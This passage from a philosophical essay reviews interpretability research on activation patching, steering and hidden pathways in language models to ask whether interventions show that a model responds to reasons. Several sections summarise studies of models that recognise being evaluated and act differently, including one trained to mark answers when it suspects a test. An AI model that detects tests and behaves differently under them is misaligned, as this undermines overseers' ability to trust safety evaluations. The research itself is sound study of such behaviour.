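They also argued that Makelov's test rejects good directions. In the small network, the third value carries x. Removing the part of its direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But this happens only because the direction is left at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one, and if we stretch the direction to that length, the output is 5 again. The good direction then passes the test, but so does the supposedly illusory one, because removing the ignored part leaves both on the same line. The small network therefore can't settle whether the test works.

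Makelov and colleagues themselves called the distinction between directions artificial in this network, because rotating its hidden values lets the directions swap roles. They think real networks are different, since a similar rotation would have to mix separate components. Wu and colleagues reply that natural activations will generally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that this is a fact about how networks represent things. They also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for training and testing each direction on a single pair of facts, so that the direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer.

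The two groups agreed on most of the measurements. Both located the information about name order in the main activation after the same layer, and both found that patching the block of neurons changed almost no answers. They disagreed about whether "illusion" is a fair word and about how often the problem occurs in practice.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain more generally how training can produce such patches. Suppose the source activation differs from the target by (1, 0), and the score responds equally to both neurons. Copying the whole activation raises the score by 1. Patching only along the direction that raises it most adds 1.207, because this leaves out a direction that would have lowered it by 0.207. In Makelov's case, the score responds only to the second neuron, so copying the whole activation does nothing, but patching along the diagonal still raises the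 score by 0.5.

Training that always rewards a larger effect tends to select these diagonals. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained patches to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing every trained patch with a copy of the whole activation at the same place. That comparison would have raised doubts about Makelov's block of neurons, where the trained direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but copying the whole activation increased it. It would not have caught the patch in the small network, because copying all three hidden values also changes the output from 1 to 5.

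### Hidden pathways planted in language models

Small networks show what can go wrong, but nobody knows which route an intervention uses in an ordinary language model. Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this in the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, which varied the model, the task, and the pathway's type and location.

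The models made simple grammatical choices. In the agreement task, they chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the gender task, they chose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit switched on only when activity in some direction rose slightly above the highest level any test prompt produced. The planted pathways therefore did nothing on ordinary prompts, but an intervention could activate them.

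Liu and Chen could also switch the pathways off. If an intervention produced the expected answer with the pathways on and the other answer with them off, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success. They then tested whether various measures could identify these cases among the successful interventions.

Two of the measures used only the altered activation. One was its distance from the nearest natural activation, and the other, local PCA, was its distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations. Liu and Chen scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect measure scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On the gender task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, because wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural activations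 than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change to the activation can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger push.

This is a problem for checking a patch by measuring how unusual it looks. It also raises a doubt about Grant's auxiliary loss, which reduces the distance between altered and natural activations at the place where distance was least informative.

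### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen had more success with a measure called Hidden-Pathway Contribution, which examines the layers above the intervention. They first run the model on ordinary prompts and record the range of each later neuron in runs that end in the same answer, ignoring the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention and clamp those neurons, which means bringing any value outside its range back to the nearest limit. If d is the logit difference after the intervention, and d_clamped is the logit difference with clamping as well, then

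HPC = max(0, sign(d) × (d − d_clamped)) / (median of |d| on ordinary prompts)

Suppose a patch gives "are" a lead of 4 over "is", clamping cuts the lead to 1, and a typical lead on ordinary prompts is 3. The contribution is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so activity outside the natural range added as much to the lead as a typical lead in total. A divergence that has no effect on later layers scores zero, because clamping it doesn't change the lead.

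The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for each type of planted pathway across the four models and both tasks. The last column is for a version that moves the later activations towards nearby natural ones before clamping them.

| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Moving, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units, normally silent | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
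| One existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons, each kept in its natural range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping works well for the first three types, where at least some neurons go outside their natural range. This is partly by design, since clamping the new units to zero is almost the same as switching off the pathway. Liu and Chen treat the high scores on these types as a basic check of the method, not as evidence that it would be reliable in practice.

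The fourth type is a harder test because each neuron stays within its own range and only the combination is unnatural, as in the proof about the circle. On this type, clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 for the three larger models. Moving the activations first raised most of these scores, but the method still did no better than guessing for Qwen on the gender task. The proposal to keep later activity within its natural range is therefore sound only if it covers combinations of neurons, and nobody yet has a reliable test for those.

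### How often trained patches use hidden pathways

When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on the altered models, it often found the planted pathways. On the gender task, planted pathways of the first three types supplied more than half of the lead in 81% to 100% of its successes. On the agreement task, this was true of 0.2% to 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. Neither the training nor the accuracy score distinguishes these pathways from the model's own mechanism, and training seems to use whichever is easier.

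On GPT-2, Liu and Chen also tried penalising unnatural activity in the later layers during training. For the first three types of pathway on the gender task, this cut the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the search still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases. The penalty did not help when they barred the search from the directions that mattered most to the model. The search then succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its successes still relied mainly on the planted pathways.

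These results show what happens when an easy hidden pathway exists, but give little evidence of how often one does. Liu and Chen therefore repeated the interventions on unmodified models and counted successes with a Hidden-Pathway Contribution above 1. The share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen, for full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary alignment search. The mean-difference patches included steering at strengths of up to 5, so fairly strong steering did not usually push individual neurons far enough outside their range to account for the answer.

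The exception came from a search in Qwen that excluded the main directions of variation in the activations and the direction that an ordinary search had found. On the agreement task, 49 of its 154 successes had a contribution above 1 when it excluded one main direction, and 47 of 155 did when it excluded four, or about 30% in each case. All of these cases occurred at the last word of the prompt. Liu and Chen call them only candidates for a wrong mechanism, because an unmodified model has no pathway to switch off as a check. A similar search in Pythia-6.9B produced 2,232 successes and no candidates.

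The low figures for ordinary interventions are encouraging, but they don't rule out hidden pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within it. The measure also covers only certain neurons at the last word and leaves out attention heads. None of these experiments gave a model a moral reason, and choosing between "is" and "are" is very different from weighing a danger to a buyer against a shop's instructions.

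### When another component takes over

Liu and Chen also mention the complication of self-repair, in which later components may compensate when an experimenter changes or removes part of a network. Clamping can itself trigger self-repair, and the clamped run then no longer shows what the model would have done if only the unnatural activity had been removed.

Makelov and colleagues cite work by Thomas McGrath and others on the same effect in ordinary patching. Some components are normally dormant on a task and become active when an experimenter removes another component. The answer then changes little, so the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the removed component was unimportant. Suppose one attention head normally carries information about danger to the last word of the heater seller's prompt. If an experimenter disables it and a second head takes over, the seller still warns the buyer,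 even though the warning ordinarily depends on the first head.

One could count the second head as part of the seller's ordinary mechanism, because training produced it along with everything else and nobody installed it from outside the way Black installed his device. If we think of the seller as McKenna's camera, the second head is another of its subsystems.

But a mechanism can be part of the agent and still be the wrong one to test. Suppose Jones has a lifelong superstition that decides his vote whenever his deliberation stalls. The superstition is his own, but a vote based on it would be weak evidence of how well his deliberation responds to reasons. If he deliberated normally on election day, the superstition did not affect his vote, so Fischer and Ravizza's test should exclude it. Similarly, a warning that comes from the second head is weak evidence about a reply that came from the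 first.

The answer may depend on when the second head becomes active. It might also take over on ordinary prompts, for example when the notes describe a leak so vaguely that the first head barely responds. It would then be one of the seller's normal ways of dealing with danger, and a broad description of the mechanism could reasonably include it. But if it becomes active only after an experimenter disables the first head, it is a hidden pathway by Grant's definition, even though it came from the seller's own training.

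## How models behave while they are being steered

Self-repair happens inside the network, but some language models also correct the effects of steering in the text they write. Suppose someone steers the heater seller towards soup recipes, and halfway through its reply the seller says it has made a mistake and goes back to the heater. Its ordinary mechanism may still be running, or the steering may have triggered a response that would never appear in an ordinary conversation with a buyer.

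### Recovering from irrelevant steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models (Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2) for 38 simple explanations while steering them towards unrelated subjects. Most of the steering directions were single features from sparse autoencoders, excluding any that the request itself strongly activated. The researchers added the direction at every word of the reply. For each direction, they aimed for a strength at which first attempts at an answer scored about 30 out of 100.

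In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered towards the topic of body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, though it included a stray reference to Snell's law, a law of optics. A second language model, acting as judge, scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

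The judge counted a new attempt only if the model explicitly started again, and a reply counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 replies and recovered in 3.8%. The other four models recovered in under 1% of replies. When McKenzie and colleagues instead steered Llama-3.3-70B with contrastive vectors made from random Wikipedia articles, it recovered in 3.6% of 278 replies, so the effect does not depend on autoencoders. The measure misses models that drift back to the subject without saying so, and the smaller models may drift back more often than their recovery rates reflect.

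Without steering, no model started again in any of 7,892 replies. This doesn't show that starting again is a special response to steering, because the unsteered replies scored about 91 on average and left little to correct. McKenzie and colleagues therefore ran a prefilling control, in which the unsteered Llama-3.3-70B continued from the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered replies as if it had written them. It started again in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these new attempts were better. On the same requests, the steered model started again in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its new attempts were better.

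The unsteered model can therefore make these corrections just by processing the text so far, and it does so more often and more successfully than the steered model. This supports the view that steering weakens the ordinary mechanism but doesn't disable it. If so, the recovery rate under steering underestimates how well the unsteered model would deal with the same mistake.

The evidence for a special response comes from what happens after the correction. Using 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of the steered text under three conditions. It scored 8.7 with no opening supplied, 30.4 after a relevant opening written by the unsteered model, and 54.5 when it was the model's own text after a correction. Having relevant text to continue from explains only about half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might explain the rest, or some internal process might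 be opposing the steering. Selection could also contribute, because the 447 cases included only successful second attempts, and the comparison texts weren't filtered this way.

They also found 26 autoencoder features linked to self-correction. Switching these off during steering cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. When they switched off random features with similar activity instead, the rate was 4.2%, and the difference from 3.8% is within the margin of error. They had found the self-correction features by shuffling unsteered replies among the requests and looking for features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs. The features therefore respond to relevance even without steering, which again favours the first reading. I think that reading explains the restarts well, but it is still unclear what keeps the model on the subject afterwards.

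A recovery can also mislead the experimenter. Suppose we steer the seller towards danger while its notes mention only a scratched casing. It begins to warn the buyer, then takes the warning back because nothing in the notes supports it. We might conclude that danger does not affect what this seller says, when the seller has corrected a mistake we caused. If the leak had been in the notes, the seller would have had no reason to take the warning back.

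### Detecting injected concepts

Models can correct a reply in this way only after it has gone wrong. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether a model can report steering before its text reveals it. Lindsey told Anthropic's Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then added a steering vector for a concept on some of the trials. The models sometimes reported an injection and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, identified an injected vector for "all caps" and reported the injection at the start of its reply. Lindsey warns that the model's descriptions of the experience, such as "overly intense", may be embellishments suggested by the prompt.

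Two later studies repeated the experiment on openly available models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mainly used Gemma3-27B and 500 concepts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The table shows how often each model reported an injection when there was one, along with its false positive rate. For Qwen and Llama, it shows the layers with the highest and lowest detection rates. Injection strengths can't be compared between models because each model has its own vectors.

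| Model | Layer | Strength | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 37 | 2 | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal direction removed | 37 | 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma3-27B before assistant training | 37 | up to 4 | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30 | average of 3.5 to 6 | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80 | average of 3.5 to 6 | 3.6% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30 | average of 7 to 10 | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
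| Llama 3.1 405B | 70 | average of 7 to 10 | 4.3% | 0 of 50 |

Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one, so it was not detecting anything. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to detect injections first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Removing the refusal direction, which contributes to a model's refusals, made Gemma report far more of the injections. The researchers suggest that assistant training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this hides some of what they can detect.

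The models were much worse at naming the concept. Qwen named it correctly in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9%. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, but they should have resembled the concept if the models had partial information about it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

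Steering might simply make a model more likely to say yes. When Qwen was steered at layer 30 with a strength of 6, it claimed in 29% of its coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections more often than that at the same layer, so a tendency to say yes doesn't seem to explain the whole effect there. At many other layers, though, Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection as often as it claimed this about itself. The heater seller's warnings begin with "Yes", so a tendency to say yes could also explain some of its warnings under steering.

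*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives evidence that Gemma's reports of an injection don't come from a single direction that promotes "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and steered it with the difference between their vectors, in both directions. If one direction promoted "yes", its opposite should promote "no", but in 23.3% of pairs both led Gemma to report an injection. The researchers trace the reports to features just after the injection that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise produce a "No".

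### What situation the model is responding to

On the what-if reading, adding the danger vector shows how the heater seller would respond to a dangerous heater. But if the network detects only that something is unusual, part of its response may be to the intervention itself. Suppose someone secretly drugs Jones on election day, and he feels so odd that he stays at home. That doesn't show how he would respond to bad news about Reagan. Similarly, the seller might become more cautious whenever something disturbs its activations. It would then warn buyers whether we added the danger vector or a soup vector of the same size.

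The content of an injected vector still has an effect, because steered models tend to talk about the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald think this tendency explains how models name the concept correctly when they do. When they stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt, it named the concept correctly far less often. A danger vector could therefore push the seller's reply towards danger and separately trigger a response to being disturbed, and the logit difference would combine the two effects.

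It is uncertain how much this matters in ordinary steering experiments, where nobody asks the model about injections. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a model asked only whether it noticed anything unusual detected fewer injections and gave more false alarms. Models that can detect steering don't necessarily resist it. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) fine-tuned models to detect steering, with up to 95.5% success. In the five models tested on factual questions, steering towards wrong answers worked 4 to 25 percentage points more often after this training.

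### Steering a model's representation of being tested

We can check the what-if reading more directly if we know how a model behaves in the situation that the steering is meant to imitate. Safety tests provide such cases. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, so researchers try to steer it into acting as it would in deployment (ordinary use). The results are informative only if the steered model does what the deployed model would do.

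*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. They therefore knew in advance that the model should leave out type hints when steered towards deployment, and steering did reduce them.

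Donnelly and colleagues built a model whose answers show more generally whether it recognises a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that put a section sign, §, in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training made the model stop discussing tests in its reasoning but keep using the sign. The final model used the sign mostly on exam-like questions, the same questions that the original model tended to call test questions.

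They made a mean-difference steering vector from the original model's activations on 16 pairs of sentences, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". They steered the trained model at six of its 64 layers and compared the results with those from three changes to its instructions. The changes told the model that this was an evaluation, that it was not an evaluation, or that it was in deployment. The table shows how often the model used the sign on exam questions (MMLU), reasoning problems (BBH), harmful requests (HarmBench) and real conversations with users (WildChat).

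| Condition | MMLU | BBH | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 99.7% | 63.2% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Told "evaluation" | 99.9% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Steered towards evaluation | 99.9% | 62.6% | 40.8% | 37.5% |
| Told "not an evaluation" | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Told "deployment" | 98.3% | 61.0% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| Steered towards deployment | 90.6% | 37.9% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

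Steering mostly moved the model in the right direction, but often not far enough. On HarmBench, it recovered 0.40 of the change produced by telling the model about an evaluation. On MMLU, it recovered only 0.09 of the change produced by telling the model that this was not an evaluation. From the steered runs alone, a researcher would have predicted that the model would still use the sign on nine in ten exam questions if it did not think it was being evaluated. Judging by the instructed runs, it would hardly use the sign at all.

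But steering went too far compared with the deployment instruction. Donnelly and colleagues point out that someone can test a deployed model, so this instruction doesn't rule out a test. How accurate the steering was therefore depends on which situation we wanted it to imitate. The evaluation instruction is also an imperfect standard, because the training data included replies written under a similar instruction, and the model may have learned to follow it directly.

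Donnelly and colleagues also read this direction in the model's unsteered activations to predict when the model would use the sign. Readings taken just before the reasoning began predicted this no better than chance on three of four sets of prompts. The exception was BBH, where the first word of the prompt is almost enough to make the prediction. So adding a vector can change a behaviour even when the vector is a poor predictor of when the model produces that behaviour by itself. We would expect this if steering worked through a different route from the one the model normally uses. The result isn't conclusive, because each prediction came from one layer and one position, and the direction may be more informative elsewhere.

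Their comparison of five steering vectors doesn't settle the matter, because the experimenters designed all five to represent being tested. Each vector changed how often the model used the sign, but the comparison doesn't show what an unrelated vector of the same size would have done.

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied three models that had no trained sign. They found directions that separated reasoning about being tested from other reasoning, and added or subtracted them in the 800 rows of weights that matched them best. Because this changes the weights, the edited model is strictly a different agent in the sense used here. The edits changed how often the models mentioned being tested, as intended. On one set of prompts, the share of QwQ-32B's replies that mentioned it rose from 17.7% to 57.9% with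 one edit and fell to 0.8% with the opposite edit.

Abdelnabi and Salem then gave the models 150 harmful tasks in two versions, one about a real institution and one about an obviously made-up one. A task might be to forge a transcript from Stanford University or from "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the task.

| Model | Made-up, no edit | Real, no edit | Real, towards awareness | Real, away from awareness |
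|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 69.7% | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.5% | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 20.8% | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

There is no ground truth here for how the models act in deployment, but the made-up version works as a rough prompt test because it hints that the task is not real. Editing towards awareness produced 0.60 times the change between the two versions in QwQ, 0.12 times in Qwen3 and 1.76 times in Distill-Qwen.

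Editing Qwen3 in either direction made it carry out more real tasks. Editing away from test awareness also raised the share of made-up tasks it carried out from 37.5% to 68.0%. If the made-up names had increased compliance by making the model more aware of a test, this edit should have lowered that share. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that reasoning about tests had made Qwen3 less likely to take harmful actions. The edit may also have damaged whatever normally makes the model refuse. An edit of the same size in an unrelated direction would help distinguish these explanations.

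### How strength changes behaviour and coherence

All these results depend on the steering strength, α. When McKenzie and colleagues tried ten strengths on Llama-3.3-70B, weak steering had little effect and strong steering made the replies repetitive or nonsensical. The model started again most often, in 2.7% of replies, at a strength slightly below the one that lowered first attempts to a score of 30. They would have found less recovery at strengths well above or below this.

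Replies can quickly become incoherent as steering strength rises. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports steering Qwen3.5-27B at several strengths on 313 harmful requests. At a strength of 1, all 313 replies were coherent, and only one was also harmful enough to count as misaligned. At 3, 63 were coherent, and at 5, 4 were. The rate of coherent, harmful replies was therefore low at 1 because the model behaved as usual, and low at 5 because almost none of its replies were coherent.

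The most effective strengths often do this damage. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tests vectors that make prose calmer or stormier, at strengths from 5% to 50% of the usual size of an activation. High strengths in the middle layers controlled the writing best but made it less coherent. Steering calm prose to be stormy was also easier than the reverse, so a vector's effect can depend on the text it acts on. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), increasing the strength of uniform steering in Qwen3.6-27B moved activations further from their unsteered values, and the text became less coherent.

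*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives a theory of how the probabilities of words change with α. Its predictions about the next word mostly held, though less well for steering in early layers. Its predictions about how often a concept appears in longer outputs were right more often than wrong, and were better for easy concepts such as joy than for harder ones such as lying. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that some concepts are "anti-steerable", meaning the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. So if steering the seller towards danger fails, the cause could be a bad vector, and the failure doesn't show that the seller ignores danger.

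Researchers often choose α by its side effects. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes searching for the strength at which each steering method reaches the same coherence, so that the comparison is fair. Donnelly and colleagues allowed accuracy on general-knowledge questions to fall by at most 5 percentage points. Steering towards deployment at 12% of the usual activation size cut the use of the sign on these questions from 98.1% to 46.6%, while accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. At 14%, use of the sign fell to 29.6%, but accuracy fell by 7.4 points. Limits like these exclude obvious damage, but a model can still write fluent and accurate text when its activations are far from the natural distribution.

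Discarding incoherent replies can also make detection rates misleading. Lederman and Mahowald leave these replies out of their rates, which is reasonable because a garbled reply doesn't show whether the model detected the steering. But they kept strengths at which as few as 5% of replies at some layer might be coherent. Suppose the heater seller produced nonsense in 19 of 20 steered runs and warned the buyer in the other one. Its warning rate among coherent replies would be 100%, even though the steering had nearly always stopped it from answering. A warning that appeared only at such a strength would also be a doubtful case of reactivity.

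## Whether changing an internal state gives the agent a reason

Even a fluent warning at a moderate steering strength may not show how the heater seller responds to reasons, because steering may not give it a reason. Todd and Tognazzini's statement of weak reactivity requires a scenario that contains a sufficient reason to do otherwise. A patched or steered run contains no such reason, since the notes still describe a scratched casing and no leak. At best, the intervention puts the seller into the state it would be in if it thought the heater was dangerous. This is more like planting a false belief in Jones's head than telling him something terrible and true about Reagan.

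Under a strict reading of the definition, the run is not one of its scenarios. It can still be evidence about one of them, in which the heater has leaked and the seller has registered the leak. The quality of that evidence depends on where in the process the experimenter intervenes.

### Reading, weighing and choosing

We can divide the seller's process into three stages. The seller first reads the notes and picks out the fact that the heater leaked carbon monoxide. It then represents this fact as a danger to the buyer, which counts against selling the heater without a warning. Finally, it chooses what to say. Receptivity covers the first two stages, because someone could know that a heater gives off carbon monoxide and not see this as a reason to mention it. Reactivity is the step from the represented danger to the choice.

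| What the experimenter changes | Example | What a new reply can show |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | write the leak into the notes | the seller registers the leak and acts on it |
| The fact | copy activations at the words "carbon monoxide" | given the fact, the seller treats it as a danger and acts on it |
| The danger | swap the danger variable, or add v | given the danger, the seller acts on it |
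| The choice | add a direction that promotes "Yes" | the reply can change |

Patching in a representation of danger skips recognition, so it can provide evidence about reactivity but not receptivity. Suppose a careless seller has a logit difference of −2.0 without the leak and −1.8 with it, but +2.5 when an experimenter patches in the representation of danger from a prompt containing the words "this product is dangerous". The patching result suggests that the seller would act on a danger if it registered one. Only the prompt test shows that the seller almost never infers danger from "carbon monoxide".

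Steering the choice itself tests neither capacity. Adding a direction that promotes "Yes" would make a seller give warnings even if it had no representation of danger, much as Black's computer would make someone who had never heard of Reagan vote for him.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found something like the last two stages in three chat models (Llama2-chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B). They recorded activations at the last word of a user's request and at the end of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. Activations at the last word grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model wrongly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Activations at the end of the prompt grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

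Zhao and colleagues made a steering vector from each contrast and added it to harmless requests. In Llama3, the harmfulness vector produced refusals in 94% of cases at its best layer, and the refusal vector in 100%. The harmfulness vector was much less effective in the other two models. Judged only by refusals in Llama3, the two vectors look nearly interchangeable.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers added a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The models had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Steering towards harmfulness made the models switch to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left them at "No".

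This is good evidence that the harmfulness vector does more than trigger refusals. It is weaker evidence that the refusal vector doesn't change how harmful the model judges the request to be, because refusals also often begin with "No". If the refusal vector had made the request seem more harmful while also promoting "No", the second effect could have hidden the first. Labelling the answers A and B would separate the two effects better.

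In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained the models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their activations at the last word of these requests were still grouped with those for other harmful requests. Training changed the models' choices but apparently left the earlier representation of harmfulness in place.

### Whether there are stages to separate

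A model might have no such stages. It might go from the notes to the reply through many overlapping steps, none of which represents danger before the choice begins. An experimenter who tried to patch the danger would then be changing some mixture of fact, evaluation and decision.

The stages do not need to occupy separate parts of the network, though. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an audit of one model's activity on 54 moral prompts, notes that widely distributed computation can still implement moral reasoning. But an experimenter must be able to change one stage without changing the others. The best evidence would come from two interventions. Changing a danger variable would affect several decisions, such as whether to warn the buyer, lower the price or withdraw the heater from sale. A second intervention would change one of these decisions and leave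 the seller's assessment of the danger as it was.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) reports evidence that partly supports separate stages. The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases and kept the 227 pairs whose meaning five annotators confirmed. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differ by another standard, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip) or manners. In 14 models with 1 to 14 billion weights, the researchers ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced one attention head's output with its output on the better phrase, and measured how far the model's verdict moved.

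The ten heads tested in each model had already been picked for their effect on other moral examples. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads carried the same share of the total effect for the other standards as for morality (ratio 1.00, 97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. With "morally" in the prompt, disabling the ten heads removed a median of 23% of the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs and 28% in pairs that differed by another standard.

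The models could still tell the standards apart. When asked to complete "is a matter of", they favoured the annotators' standard for 81% to 92% of prompts. A classifier identified the standard from the output of the ten chosen heads 83% of the time, but it did just as well with ten random heads. So information about which standard applies is widely represented in the models, and the verdict depends partly on components that treat all the standards alike. An experimenter who patched those components in the heater seller would change whether something seems bad, not whether it seems dangerous.

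### Acting for that reason

The last clause of weak reactivity requires the agent to do otherwise "for that reason". A shop assistant who knows about the leak, but warns the buyer only to annoy the shop's owner, has recognised the reason to warn the buyer and has done so, but not for that reason.

Suppose one steering vector encodes danger and another encodes a cautious tone, and both raise the heater seller's logit difference to +3.1. If the buyer asks whether the heater is safe, the seller's answer would expose a vector for the word "Yes", but it would not distinguish caution from danger, because a cautious seller will also hesitate to call a heater safe. The experimenter needs cases where danger and caution lead to different behaviour.

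| Control | If the vector encodes danger | If it encodes a cautious tone |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer asks only about the delivery date | the seller gives a definite date, perhaps with a warning | the seller hedges about the date |
| The buyer wants a stage prop that will never be connected to gas | the warning weakens | the warning stays much the same |
| The vector is present only at the words for one of two heaters, and the seller must withdraw one from sale | it withdraws that heater | it has no steady preference |
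| The seller fills in a hazard form with the answers A and B | it reports a hazard more often | little changes |

The stage prop case is probably the most useful of these. A reason depends on the rest of the situation, so a seller who is acting because of the danger should care less about it when nobody will light the heater.

A third possibility is that v encodes only that something is bad, rather than danger or caution in particular. Liga and colleagues made a steering vector from the acceptable and unacceptable conduct in their non-moral pairs. In all 14 models, adding it made verdicts more favourable for moral pairs, non-moral pairs and even descriptions of things. The heater experiment therefore also needs a vector for products that are poor but safe, such as a radio with bad sound. If that vector produces as many warnings as v does, the warnings are not a response to danger. More specific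 moral vectors may exist. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering 14 models of 7 to 70 billion weights along directions for particular moral concerns predictably shifted the related behaviour.

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) ran a control of this type in *Echoes of Deeds*. In one of their scenarios, a model plays Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. The prompt also mentions something good, neutral or bad that Alex did before, which has no bearing on the money. They subtracted the average activation for neutral histories from the average for good ones. In eight models with 1 to 9 billion weights, they then scaled this difference to 10% of the usual size of an activation and added it to or subtracted it from the activations for prompts with neutral histories.

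Adding the moral vector raised the probability of the morally best choice by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered that probability by up to 16.4. The moral vector had a larger effect than a vector built from pleasant but not moral events in 14 of 16 comparisons at the same layer and strength, by up to 23.4 points. General pleasantness therefore does not explain most of the results.

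But Alex's past kindness is not a reason to return the €30, which Alex ought to return anyway. This looks like a clear case in which changing an internal state, here with the vector, improves the model's choice without giving it a better reason for that choice. The contrast is sharper in OLMo 2 7B. Reading about a good deed instead of a neutral one raised the model's probability of making the best choice by only 0.9 points, and the confidence interval included zero, although the researchers could tell the two histories apart from its activations in 75% of pairs. One could say that the model represented the history, which rightly had little effect on its choice. Steering then changed that choice more than the history did.

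Prompt tests can also fail the last clause. *CORDA* (2026) describes models that avoid causing direct personal harm even when their instructions tell them to minimise total harm and sacrificing one person would save five. Although these models look principled, they may be relying on a trained habit of avoiding harm. Giving a stock safety notice would be a similar habit in the heater seller, and the stage prop would be a good way to detect it.

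### Fred and extreme strengths

Now suppose the leak is in the notes, the seller still answers "No", and only a very strong dose of v produces a coherent warning. Mele's agoraphobic Fred, who would have left home only for a raging fire, seems to be in a similar position. If the fire is enough to make Fred weakly reactive, perhaps the strong dose is enough to make the seller weakly reactive too.

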